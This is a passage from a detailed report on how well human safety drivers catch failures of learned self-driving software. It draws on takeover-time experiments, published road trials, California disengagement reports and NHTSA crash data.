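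However, one mistake may not be enough to make people doubt the car. In the second experiment, the car drifted slowly into the next lane 15 minutes before the rubbish bag appeared. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing and let the car return by itself, which took between 8 and 18 seconds. Five of the 16 later hit the bag, about the same share as among drivers who had seen no drift. Sixteen people are too few to rule out that seeing the drift helped, but there is no sign that it helped much.

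*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a similar crash on a real road. In December 2022, a car with Level 2 assistance approached roadworks on a well-lit urban expressway. It braked and steered too late, gave no warning and hit a construction vehicle. The paper attributes the crash to both the missing warning and the driver's over-reliance on the system.

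### Takeover times with and without a warning

Most takeover experiments measure how quickly people respond to a warning to take control. Safety drivers mostly face failures that come without a warning, so these results can mislead. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Only 34 of the 520 experimental conditions had no warning.

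When Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, a warning shortened the takeover by 0.58 seconds on average. At 30 mph a car covers nearly eight metres in that time. Across studies, however, the mean was shorter without a warning, at 2.40 seconds against 2.75 seconds with one. Studies without a warning more often involved Level 2 systems, whose drivers are supposed to be watching the road already, while people in studies with a warning were more often busy with something else.

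People can respond faster than these times. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, reviewed 83 articles and found that people take about 0.27 seconds longer for each extra second they have before a collision. In the most urgent situations that Zhang and colleagues studied, the mean fell to 2.25 seconds. They included only studies in which people had their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, so a safety driver whose hands hover over the wheel should be faster.

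The miss rate depends on the slowest responses, so a fast average is not enough. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.82) between the mean and the spread of takeover times. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore also tend to produce some very slow takeovers. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to the mean, and closing the eyes added 1.19 seconds.

McDonald and colleagues found few direct studies of silent failures. In one, the automation switched itself off after the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to steer steadily again. This is useful evidence about distracted safety drivers, but not about those watching the road. It also suggests that drivers who take over after long inattention don't drive well at first, so even a timely intervention can go wrong.

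### Faults in the steering and brakes

In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), Paula, Bauder and colleagues reproduced a steering fault they had recorded in real cars with Volkswagen's and Tesla's driver assistance. Above about 86 km/h, the car runs wide on a bend with a radius of 190 metres because a UN rule limits these systems to 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration. This limit on steering authority caused the kind of dangerous movement that such limits are meant to prevent, so a developer who limits steering also has to make the software slow down enough for bends.

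The researchers tested 32 people in a moving simulator built from a Volkswagen Golf. After nearly nine kilometres of faultless driving, the car crossed the centre line in a bend, with an oncoming vehicle less than three seconds away. One participant had been steering manually. None of the other 31 kept the car in its lane, and all said they had felt the need to act only when the car was close to the line or crossing it. Their steering reaction times, measured from when the tyre touched the line, were 1.18 to 1.74 seconds.

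The usual reaction time given for a surprised driver to brake is 1.0 to 1.5 seconds. It comes from a German government review of 160 sources on manual driving, which Paula and colleagues summarise. Steering reactions are 0.1 to 0.2 seconds shorter. So people supervising the automation steered about a third of a second later than surprised drivers who were already steering, roughly the time it takes to put hands back on the wheel. Drivers who expect an event brake after about 0.7 seconds.

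Shen and colleagues found a larger difference in another experiment that Paula and colleagues cite. When a gust of wind pushed the car towards oncoming traffic on a straight road, people steering manually took 0.69 seconds on average to respond, and people with the automation on took 1.27 seconds.

The table below combines these times with the earlier calculation of how far a wrong steer moves a car at 30 mph under limits of 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³. The car has 0.8 metres to spare on each side.

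| Driver | Time to first steering response | Sideways movement by then |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving, expects the event | 0.5–0.6 s | 0.1–0.2 m |
| Manual driving, gust of wind | 0.69 s | 0.3 m |
| Automation on, gust of wind | 1.27 s | 1.5 m |
| Automation on, runs wide in a bend | 1.18–1.74 s | 1.2–3.2 m |
| Pooled studies without a warning | 2.40 s | 6.7 m |

The comparison is approximate, because a driver feels a sudden swerve and may respond to it sooner than to a car that gradually runs wide, and because the pooled studies include braking as well as steering. But the car stays in its lane only in the first two rows, which both describe people who were already steering. A limit of 3 m/s² therefore protects other road users only if the safety driver responds like someone who is driving rather than supervising. With both limits halved, the car in the gust of wind would have moved about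 0.7 metres, which still leaves almost no room.

None of these experiments varied the size of the steering fault, so they do not establish the largest swerve that most people can correct. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. The slow drift in Victor's second experiment happened in a real car, and more than a third of the drivers did not correct it.

Paula and colleagues also staged a false alarm, in which the emergency braking stopped the car for no reason while a lorry followed behind. Participants could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator, and 25 of the 32 failed to do so. Half of the group had received written instructions on how to override the system, so at least nine people failed despite having the instructions. Pressing the accelerator in an emergency is contrary to drivers' habits. Developers should therefore let safety drivers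 cancel unwanted braking with a more natural action, or have them practise pressing the accelerator until it becomes automatic.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied drivers' failures to respond to hazards. In a simulator, 48 drivers familiar with driver assistance each faced six silent failures involving hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. All of them had experienced a practice failure beforehand. Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events with a recorded outcome, or about 15 per cent.

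The true collision rate would probably have been higher, because the simulator counted any firm touch of the brake or turn of the wheel as a success and skipped the rest of the event. On average, drivers took over about 1.1 seconds before the collision, with a standard deviation of almost a second. Even if the brakes work at full strength immediately, a car travelling at 30 mph needs at least the distance it would cover in 0.84 seconds at that speed to stop, so many of the later takeovers would have come too late.

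The odds of taking over were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about nine times higher when the hazard was in view from the start than when something hid it. A single miss rate for a test fleet would hide these differences. A developer whose drivers have performed well on sunny afternoons has little evidence about how they will respond to a hidden pedestrian after dark.

### How attention declines

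People quickly become worse at noticing rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. Most of the decline therefore happened within the first hour, long before a limit on driving hours would take effect. If safety drivers follow the same pattern, swapping roles with a colleague every half hour would help more than ending the shift an hour earlier.

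A city street is more interesting than a clock face, and a driver has other reasons to keep looking at the road. Research on driving is also less clear-cut. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings about the effects of partial automation as mixed. But a safety driver waits much longer between events. Mackworth's volunteers saw about two dozen jumps an hour, while the Shanghai car, at an average of 25 km/h, would have needed roughly one safety-related intervention an hour.

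Automation complacency is a separate problem, in which a person who may be wide awake stops checking a system because it has worked well so far. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this in 1993 with people who performed several simulated flight tasks at once while a computer handled one of them. Participants noticed about 82 per cent of the computer's failures when its reliability kept changing and about 33 per cent when it stayed constant.

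People supervising an automated car can become complacent within half an hour. In the first of Victor's experiments, where drivers received no reminders, 11 of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. The longest glance lasted almost 40 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The drivers had some reason to stop watching, because they had been told the car could drive itself for the whole trip. A company is unlikely to tell a safety driver that, but a safety driver might come to believe it after months of seeing the car drive well.

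Paula and colleagues cite a long-term study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, in which drivers took their hands off the wheel more often as they became familiar with the assistance. Victor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies, mainly from aviation and process control. It found that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at recovering when something goes wrong.

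These results support Koopman and Osyk's argument that people supervise less well as software improves. They don't show whether the miss rate could grow more than 20-fold, as the earlier worked example requires, because no experiment here followed the same people as failures went from daily to yearly.

### What training achieves

Telling people about a system's limits seems to do little to prevent crashes. In Victor's third experiment, 27 per cent of the drivers who had attended the class crashed, even though it had covered exactly the kind of failure that followed. In the second experiment, where drivers had only read a two-page manual, 31 per cent crashed. The two groups faced partly different obstacles and the second group was small, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the class.

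Practice looks more promising. Zhang and colleagues found that people took back control a full second faster the second time than the first, one of the largest effects in their analysis and nearly twice the benefit of a warning. But the second takeover usually came soon after the first, so people may have been faster because they were expecting another failure. It's unclear how much of the gain would remain a month later. Wang's experiment is also a reason for caution, because the miss rate was 15 per cent even after a practice failure.

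This evidence favours training safety drivers through repeated practice with unannounced failures. A single initial course, even a thorough one, mostly gives drivers knowledge that they may not use in the second or two when they need it.

### Cameras, displays and a second person

Reminders triggered by an eye-tracking camera can get drivers to look at the road more. After Victor and colleagues introduced attention reminders, the median share of off-road glances lasting more than two seconds fell from 11.3 to 7.0 per cent, and glances longer than eight seconds disappeared. In the second experiment, a researcher in the back seat triggered the reminders while watching video of the driver's face, so an automated system might do somewhat worse. The reminders are worthwhile because a driver who isn't looking will miss nearly everything, but 28 per cent of drivers still crashed with them. A good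 gaze record is therefore weak evidence that a safety driver would intervene in time. Timed responses to staged faults are much better evidence.

de Winter tested a different use of eye tracking in a simulator with 91 people. In some conditions the human did the driving, and the computer took control only when the eye tracker detected distraction. This arrangement would spare people the job of supervising, but it is no use for testing a learned driver, whose developers need to see what the software does when it is in charge.

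Displays that show what the software has detected or plans to do have mixed effects. Wang and colleagues projected such information onto the road ahead. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects that the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box suggested that the car had missed them. These drivers reported better awareness of the situation than drivers with no display. Others saw the car's planned path, which raised their trust in the car but did not clearly improve their awareness. Neither display had a significant direct effect on whether people took over, although those who reported better awareness took over more often.

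Extra trust may not help a safety driver, since the drivers who crashed in Victor's experiments trusted their car a great deal. If a developer can show only one kind of information, detected objects seem the better choice. However, the experiment was too small to detect moderate effects reliably. The drivers also saw the projection in their normal line of sight, whereas many test cars have a screen that draws the eyes away from the road.

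The case for a second crew member relies more on reasoning than on measurement. If two people each miss 15 per cent of failures, both will miss about 2 per cent if their misses are independent, which is unlikely. Two people who have sat through the same smooth drive may both assume that the car is about to brake, and each may wait for the other to speak. A passenger who notices a failure also has to tell the driver about it, and there is no time for that in a sudden swerve.

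A second person may help most by taking over the safety driver's other tasks. In the 1993 experiments, people whose only task was to watch the automation noticed nearly all its failures. This supports FiveAI's decision to have an engineer in the passenger seat monitor the software.

### Ordinary drivers standing in for professionals

None of the experiments with results reported here tested professional safety drivers. The closest group in recent research may be the driving assessors whom Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues studied on real roads. These experts train future driving examiners, so they were used to watching somebody else drive and judging when to step in. But there were only eight of them, and the study concerned Level 3 lane keeping, where the driver doesn't have to monitor the road continuously.

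Safety drivers probably perform better than the volunteers in most respects. They have practised taking over, they know the software is unfinished, and their job is to find its mistakes. If they keep their hands close to the wheel, they also save the third of a second that Paula's participants apparently lost. But they supervise for hours at a time over many months, and they may see the same car handle the same junction correctly hundreds of times. They can therefore become more confident or more bored than a volunteer could in a half-hour experiment.

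Researchers also often give volunteers tasks that a safety driver would be dismissed for doing. For a 2024 road safety report, the German inspection company DEKRA let people read a book, work on emails or do something else they chose while the car drove several laps and then drifted into the oncoming lane without warning. This is a reasonable way to study Level 3 cars, whose drivers are allowed to do such things, but it can't show how often people who are paid to watch would miss such an error.

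### Why the measured rates may not transfer

Participants in simulator experiments know that nobody can get hurt. Some of the drivers who hit the rubbish bag told Victor and colleagues that the test was controlled and that a collision would probably not have been dangerous. Two researchers also rode with them, one as a backup safety driver. People who believe that somebody else will prevent any real harm may let a situation develop further than they would on a street with children on the pavement, which would make the measured miss rates too high.

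Frequent failures and short trials keep participants in these experiments more alert to failure than any safety driver could stay for a year. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the car headed for a motorcycle in every automated trial, and the researchers had warned participants that the system was still in development and could cause collisions. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* used trials that lasted only 15 seconds, with participants' hands resting loosely on the wheel. *How Can I Trust You?*, which compared early and late failures, used drives of about 15 minutes. Such designs are efficient and suit research on how people decide to take over.

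In the earlier worked example, the improved software failed dangerously once in 200 shifts, or once in 1,600 hours if a shift lasts eight hours. Victor's third experiment staged a failure after half an hour, which is about 3,200 times as frequent. The lack of danger and the high frequency of failures bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either effect on safety drivers, so a company can't simply correct the 15 or 28 per cent and use the result in its safety case.

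A company can run its own experiment. If 20 safety drivers each faced one unannounced fault a month, hidden among routine laps of a closed track, the company would collect 300 results in 15 months. If the drivers corrected all 300 faults, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than one in 100 faults of that kind.

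## Road trials of learned drivers

Published road trials show how working safety drivers coped with real software failures, which the experiments on volunteers could not. Safety drivers had to intervene about every 300 metres with Wayve's best network in Cambridge in 2019, and about every 3.7 km with a Horizon Robotics network in Shanghai in 2026. They seem to have caught nearly all the dangerous mistakes, although the trials are short and none was designed to measure how often drivers missed one.

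### Networks that only steered

The first networks to drive real vehicles controlled only the steering. Hawke and colleagues trace the idea to ALVINN, which in the late 1980s chose a steering direction from camera images and laser range readings. In 2016 NVIDIA reported a network that used a single camera to follow the lane on empty roads.

In these trials, the network only steered, and a person or another system controlled the speed. This meant the network couldn't fail to brake, which is the kind of failure a control interface is least able to prevent. The trials are therefore weak evidence about supervising a network that controls both steering and speed.

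### Wayve's 2018 trial: the takeover as a training signal

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a network to control both the steering and the speed of a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg two-seat electric car. Wayve had added motors to the steering and brake and imitated the accelerator's signal electronically. The network received images from one roof camera, plus the car's current speed and steering angle, and output a new steering angle and a desired speed.

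The network learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. Each attempt, or episode, went as follows:

1. The car set off along a 250-metre stretch of private road. The training program added random variations to the network's commands so that it would try different actions.
2. The network earned reward for its forward speed for as long as it kept driving.
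3. When the car left its lane and could not recover, the safety driver took over and the episode ended.
4. The driver moved the car back to the middle of the lane, which took about 10 seconds, while the onboard computer spent about 25 seconds adjusting the network.

The total reward for an episode was the distance the car travelled before the safety driver took over. An earlier reinforcement learner, from 2007, was rewarded for staying close to a GPS track in an area without obstacles. Wayve relied on the safety driver's judgement instead, so it needed no track or map.

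The safety driver could disengage the drive-by-wire system by pressing either pedal, turning the steering wheel, flipping the automation switch or hitting the emergency stop. Exceeding 10 km/h also ended the episode. At that speed, a driver who needs one second to get the brakes working can stop the car in a little over three metres, compared with about 25 metres at 30 mph. The low speed made it reasonable to wait to intervene until the car could not recover on its own.

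| Software | Training | Takeovers in test | Metres per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | None | 34 | 7 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 | 23 |
| Network using raw images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 1 | 143 |
| Network using compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | 0 | – |

Both networks had learned to follow the lane, since a car that only drove straight needed 11 takeovers. But the test was only 250 metres long, and the table shows the best result for each network. A clean run of 250 metres can't rule out a takeover every 83 metres on average, so the test doesn't show that the second network was better than the first.

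In training, the network that used compressed images averaged 18 metres per episode, or about six seconds at 10 km/h. This puts it in the first of Koopman and Osyk's five regions, so a private road was the right place for it.

Using takeovers as a reward means the safety driver must also decide whether the network caused each one. Sometimes the driver ended an episode only because somebody else wanted to use the road, so Kendall and colleagues included an "undo" command that restored the network to its state before the episode. Larger random variations let the network explore more, but made the car's next move harder for the driver to anticipate.

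Caution seems to help training as well as safety. In Wayve's simulator, ending episodes early produced a better network than letting the car drift further.

The method has two weaknesses that get worse as the network improves. Takeovers become rarer, so the network has less to learn from, as Kendall and colleagues point out. The safety driver's attention is also likely to decline. A driver who misses a mistake fails to protect the public from it, and the network earns the same reward as it would for good driving.

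Newer work treats takeovers as flawed examples. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) trains a driving network on recorded human takeovers and creates versions of each correction shifted in time by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. This makes sense because a takeover records what a person did after something had gone wrong, and a good driver would have acted sooner. The paper tests the network in simulations built from real takeovers, so it doesn't establish how the network would behave on a road.

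### Wayve's 2019 trial in Cambridge

A year later Wayve tested on public streets that it says were in Cambridge. This network also controlled steering and speed, but it learned from 30 hours of human driving and received a command at each junction to turn left, turn right or go straight. Hawke and colleagues don't report any authority limits, so an outsider can't tell how much protection came from the interface and how much from the safety driver.

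The cars drove two routes in both directions, each about 1 km long with many junctions. The safety driver could take over whenever the network drove badly, and the researchers sorted these interventions by cause. Some causes were clearly safety problems, such as heading for a parked car or driving on the wrong side of the road. Others could be harmless, such as going straight on instead of turning left.

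Nine versions of the network covered 34.4 km in total. These are the results in metres per intervention for the three that drove furthest:

| Version | Whole route | Lane following only | Behind a pace car |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | 222 | 372 | 121 |
| Three cameras | 306 | 659 | 191 |
| Three cameras and motion information | 253 | 511 | 161 |

Every version needed more interventions when following the pace car, which travelled at up to 15 km/h and stopped periodically. The three versions also had difficulty with turns, completing 70 to 78 per cent of left turns and 82 to 87 per cent of right turns. The one-camera network often drove past narrow side roads or cut across the kerb, because its camera couldn't see that part of the street.

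The best figure is based on only 19 interventions, so the true average could plausibly be between about 200 and 510 metres, a range that includes the results of the other two versions.

To protect people, the trial ended each run after five interventions, so nobody had to supervise a network that drove badly for long. One version averaged 26 metres between interventions and covered only 260 metres in all. The rule also made the results harder to compare, because versions that failed early never reached the end of the route and so did not drive exactly the same streets as stronger versions.

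Wayve also changed one route slightly on the return leg because the safety driver couldn't see well enough at a junction. This was sensible, since a safety driver who can't see approaching traffic can't supervise. But a junction with poor visibility may also be hard for the network, so leaving it out could have improved the result. Wayve can't avoid every such junction in its London passenger service.

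### Motional in Las Vegas, with and without a safety filter

The self-driving company Motional used its network for a narrower task, choosing among paths generated by conventional software. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, DriveIRL. The conventional software detects other road users, reads a detailed map and usually generates 50 to 150 possible paths. These range from braking at 5 m/s² to accelerating at 1.5 m/s², and all of them lead back to the planned lane. The network scores each path by how closely it resembles what a skilled human would do, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. The network can't choose a swerve onto the pavement because the software generates no such path.

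A safety filter can remove dangerous paths before the network scores them. For each path, it calculates the gap to the vehicle ahead if the car follows the path for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while the vehicle ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s². The filter deletes the path if the gap would ever fall below 1.5 metres. Under these rules, a car following another at 30 mph needs a gap of about 30 metres to hold its speed for the next second.

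Unlike a control interface without cameras, this filter can prevent some failures to brake. If the car is approaching a stationary queue, the filter deletes every path that continues too fast, leaving the network only those that slow down. But the filter works only if the detection software has found the queue, and neither the filter nor the network catches a mistake in detection.

DriveIRL drove on the Las Vegas Strip after tests in simulation and on closed courses. A trained operator took over when the car behaved unsafely, and had to take over in situations the software wasn't designed for, such as roadworks and bus stops. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator made only the mandatory takeovers.

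These distances are too short to show that the filter helped. If it had made no difference, the second run would still have had about a one in five chance of avoiding any unwanted behaviour.

Motional later ran a much larger comparison, reported in *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It tested four systems in Hyundai IONIQ 5s on public roads in Las Vegas, with an experienced safety driver and a test engineer in each car. TreeIRL keeps the learned scoring but generates its paths by simulating the results of many possible speed changes.

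| Software | Miles driven | Safety takeovers | Miles per safety takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL without filter | 64 | 45 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 88 | 13 | 6.8 |
| Path search without learned scoring | 116 | 15 | 7.7 |
| TreeIRL | 268 | 15 | 17.9 |

The filter made safety takeovers nearly five times rarer. However, it also made the car drive too slowly and brake harshly more often, which could increase the risk of a rear-end collision.

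The comparison also suggests that the original demonstration was lucky. Without the filter, the first trial had one unwanted behaviour every 4.4 miles, about three times better than the later result. The routes and other parts of the software differed, but a few miles on the Strip was too short a distance to give a reliable rate.

Simulation had not predicted how large the differences would be on the road. In Motional's most realistic simulator, DriveIRL without the filter had a frontal collision in 5 per cent of runs and TreeIRL in 3 per cent. On the road, their rates of safety takeovers differed by a factor of more than 12. Part of the explanation is that not every takeover was needed to prevent a collision. When Tomov and colleagues simulated what would have happened without the takeovers, a substantial number of cases did not end in a collision.

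### Three trials from 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA's road test of *Alpamayo-R1* is the least informative of the recent trials. The paper reports that the car handled complex urban scenarios without human intervention, but it doesn't give the distance or number of drives, so the car could have driven 500 metres or 500 km.

Horizon Robotics published much more about its Shanghai trial. The car drove three laps of each of four loops, by day and night, in rain and partly on highways. Safety drivers intervened 64 times in about 236 km, and *EponaX* classes 12 of these interventions as safety-related, or 5.1 per 100 km. The paper's headline range of three to five per 100 km fits three of the loops, but the fourth had 10.3. That loop had six safety-related interventions and the others had two each, so the difference could be due to chance.

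How interventions are classified affects the failure rate more than the difference between loops does. Drivers also intervened at 24 of 570 traffic lights, which the paper counts as rule-related, separately from the 12. Some of these interventions may have been for harmless errors, such as failing to move off on green. But if the car would have run a red light in all 24 cases, the rate of dangerous failures would be about 15 per 100 km, three times the published rate.

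The company also tested variants of its network on single laps of about 20 km. Two variants scored 90.3 and 90.2 out of 100 on a benchmark of recorded drives, but on the road the first needed 9 interventions and the second 76. The second did not respond properly in any situation that called for braking or avoidance, so the safety driver had to handle them all.

That is one intervention every 256 metres, about the same rate as Wayve's networks in 2019, and the driver could not have predicted it from the benchmark scores. Developers should assume that any new version might need intervention this often until they have tested it somewhere safe.

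In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available driving networks at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in an electric van with drive-by-wire controls, a safety driver and an operator. They used quiet roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less and decided beforehand when to abort. On the 143-metre test route, they capped the software's speed commands at 4 m/s, about 9 mph.

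Huang and colleagues tested driving networks on a small number of short trips in one van, with its speed capped at 9 mph. The two networks with the highest benchmark scores completed none of their ten combined trips because they took too long to compute a plan. A much lower-scoring network completed all five of its trips. The researchers then trained it further on local recordings, which reduced its error on recorded data, but it drifted out of its lane on both of its next trips. At 9 mph, a safety driver can stop the van in about five metres, including a one-second response time. Few other limits on the software's authority protect bystanders as much, but trials under this cap can't show how the software behaves at 30 mph.

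### How far performance has moved

| Trial | Interventions counted | Average distance between them |
|---|---|---|
| Wayve, Cambridge, 2019 | All | 0.2–0.3 km |
| Horizon Robotics, Shanghai, 2026 | All | 3.7 km |
| Horizon Robotics, Shanghai, 2026 | Safety-related | 20 km |
| Motional, DriveIRL with filter, 2025 | Safety-related | 11 km |
| Motional, TreeIRL, 2025 | Safety-related | 29 km |

The distance between interventions was 12 to 17 times longer in the Shanghai trials than in the Cambridge trials seven years earlier. The true improvement could be larger or smaller, because Wayve chose short routes full of junctions while the Shanghai loops included stretches of highway, and the two companies' safety drivers may have judged bad driving differently. The Motional systems had detailed maps and did not change lanes, so their figures don't show that they would beat the Shanghai network on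 its own routes.

Safety drivers also intervene less often now. At an average of 25 km/h, the Cambridge driver intervened about every 45 seconds with the best network. The Shanghai driver would intervene about every nine minutes, and only about once an hour for a safety-related reason. The Shanghai car therefore falls between the second and third of Koopman and Osyk's regions, and the driver's attention starts to fail in the third.

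### How many failures got past the safety drivers

Tomov and colleagues don't use collisions to compare their systems on the road, because they expect the safety driver to take over before any collision happens. A safety case has to establish that assumption. Their figures provide some support for it, since the four systems needed 88 safety takeovers in 536 miles and apparently none came too late.

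Volunteers in the experiments described earlier missed 15 or 28 per cent of staged failures. If only a quarter of Motional's takeovers, 22 of them, prevented a crash, people who missed 15 per cent of such failures would have had a 97 per cent chance of at least one crash. So Motional's safety drivers probably did better than the volunteers.

How much better is unclear. If all 88 takeovers were necessary, the drivers' miss rate is probably below about 3 per cent. If only 22 were necessary, it is probably below about 13 per cent. Both limits are far above the rate of one in 1,000 used for an alert driver in the earlier worked example. These drivers also met a dangerous-looking mistake every few miles, so the result may not apply to drivers who go weeks without seeing one.

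### What intervention counts cannot show

A safety driver intervenes when they think the car is about to do something bad. Hawke and colleagues left that decision entirely to the driver, so a nervous driver might intervene twice as often as a relaxed one with the same software.

Counts also depend on the route. In Cambridge, measuring only lane following would have raised the best network's figure from 306 to 659 metres. In the first Motional trial, the operator drove about a fifth of the distance, including the places the developers had already judged unsuitable for the software. Conditions also change from lap to lap on the same route. *DriveE2E* gives this as a reason for testing in simulation, and adds that staging identical traffic on a real road could endanger other people. These problems don't explain a difference as large as 9 interventions against 76, but they may explain one of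 5 against 9 on single laps.

The most troubling influence on the intervention rate is how long a company tells its drivers to wait before taking over. Suppose software brakes later than a careful human would on 100 occasions, but by less than half a second on 90 of them. A safety driver who brakes when a careful human would intervenes 100 times, while one who waits half a second longer intervenes 10 times, so the same software looks ten times better. In the earlier example of a car approaching a queue, waiting that long turned a safe stop into a collision. A company that wants a good intervention rate therefore has a reason to ask for later takeovers, so it should judge its safety drivers on the margin they leave.

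A safety driver who stops paying attention intervenes less, which makes the software look better. A company can tell better software from worse supervision only if it also measures the drivers' attention and has someone review the recordings for software mistakes that the drivers let pass.

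## Fleet records: disengagements, crashes and simulated outcomes

Large test fleets have driven millions of miles with a safety driver aboard, far more than the published trials of learned driving software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) provides the most informative record. Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators in the driving seat and had 19 contacts with other road users, most of them minor. Waymo estimated that there would have been 46 contacts without the operators. Other fleets' records are harder to interpret because companies rarely publish how many crashes their safety drivers prevented or how much of their software is learned.

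### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California has required companies with testing permits to report each year how far their cars drove and how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The latest reports cover more than 9 million miles in the year to 30 November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The announcement doesn't separate supervised miles from driverless ones. In the previous year, companies drove 3.9 million of their 4.5 million test miles with a safety driver, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

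The campaign group behind Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* used the latest reports to compare three companies:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox's figure is three times as good as Waymo's and 94 times as good as Nuro's, but the department states, with good reason, that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

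Companies don't all count the same events as disengagements, which is why Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls them a "messy statistic". Waymo reported about 11,000 miles per disengagement in California for 2018. For Waymo's cars in Phoenix the next year, Schwall and colleagues counted every switch out of automated driving, and their results imply at least 27,000 switches, or at least one every 230 miles. Most of this nearly 50-fold difference probably comes from the definition, although the places and dates also differ.

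The reports also leave out a lot of driving, because companies don't have to include tests in other states, systems below Level 3 or cars operating under a commercial deployment permit. Waymo's 174 disengagements therefore come only from its test driving, which may involve new vehicles or difficult streets.

Even a single company's disengagement rate is hard to interpret over time. Nuro's average distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, but harder routes or safety drivers taking over sooner could have caused the drop as easily as worse software. Disengagement reports also omit any failure that the safety driver didn't notice.

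California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that replace disengagement reports. During the drafting, the California DMV explained that companies had argued they were reporting too many routine switches to manual control that had nothing to do with safety. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies will now report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven.

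This is a mixed improvement for supervised testing. The department's February proposal used SAE's definition of a system failure, which is a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. A misjudgement by the learned software at a junction may not count, although safety drivers are there to catch this kind of mistake. The hard-braking measure is more promising because it could reveal late interventions. It covers braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that slows the car by at least 3 m/s. But the proposal applied it only on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, which excludes many city streets.

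The new rules also require a safety case and 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a company may test light vehicles without one. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the department will evaluate the safety case. That evaluation is more useful than the mileage requirement, because even 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles.

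### The US crash-reporting order

Crashes are a better measure of harm than disengagements, and NHTSA has collected reports of them since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers Level 3 to Level 5 systems, including prototypes with a safety driver. A company has to report a crash if the software was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the driver took over just before impact.

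Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag opens or a vehicle needs towing. They report lesser crashes monthly. Since June 2025, they have been allowed to omit lesser crashes with damage of $1,000 or less, unless the test car struck something or was the only vehicle involved. Counts from before and after that change are not comparable. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, objected that the revision did little about companies that fail to report crashes.

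According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to disclose how many cars they run or how far they drive, so the reports alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. The public data also have no field for the type of software, so readers can't tell whether a car that crashed used learned software or hand-written rules unless the company says so in its description.

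Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed the reports for NHTSA from July 2021 to June 2025. A safety driver was aboard in about 400 of the 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles, and the software was still driving at impact in 272 of those. The share of crashes with a safety driver aboard fell from 95 per cent in 2021 to about 11 per cent in the first half of 2025 as driverless services grew, so recent national totals are of very little use for judging supervised testing.

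In 156 of the 272 crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, which was usually standing still. A safety driver can do almost nothing about that. Some of these crashes may still be partly the software's fault, if it stopped where the driver behind didn't expect it to, but a total that includes them mostly measures other people's driving. It is more useful to look at who hit whom:

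| Crashes with a safety driver aboard | Software driving: test car was struck | Software driving: test car struck another | After takeover: test car was struck | After takeover: test car struck another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 156 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 29 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| Backing | 18 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

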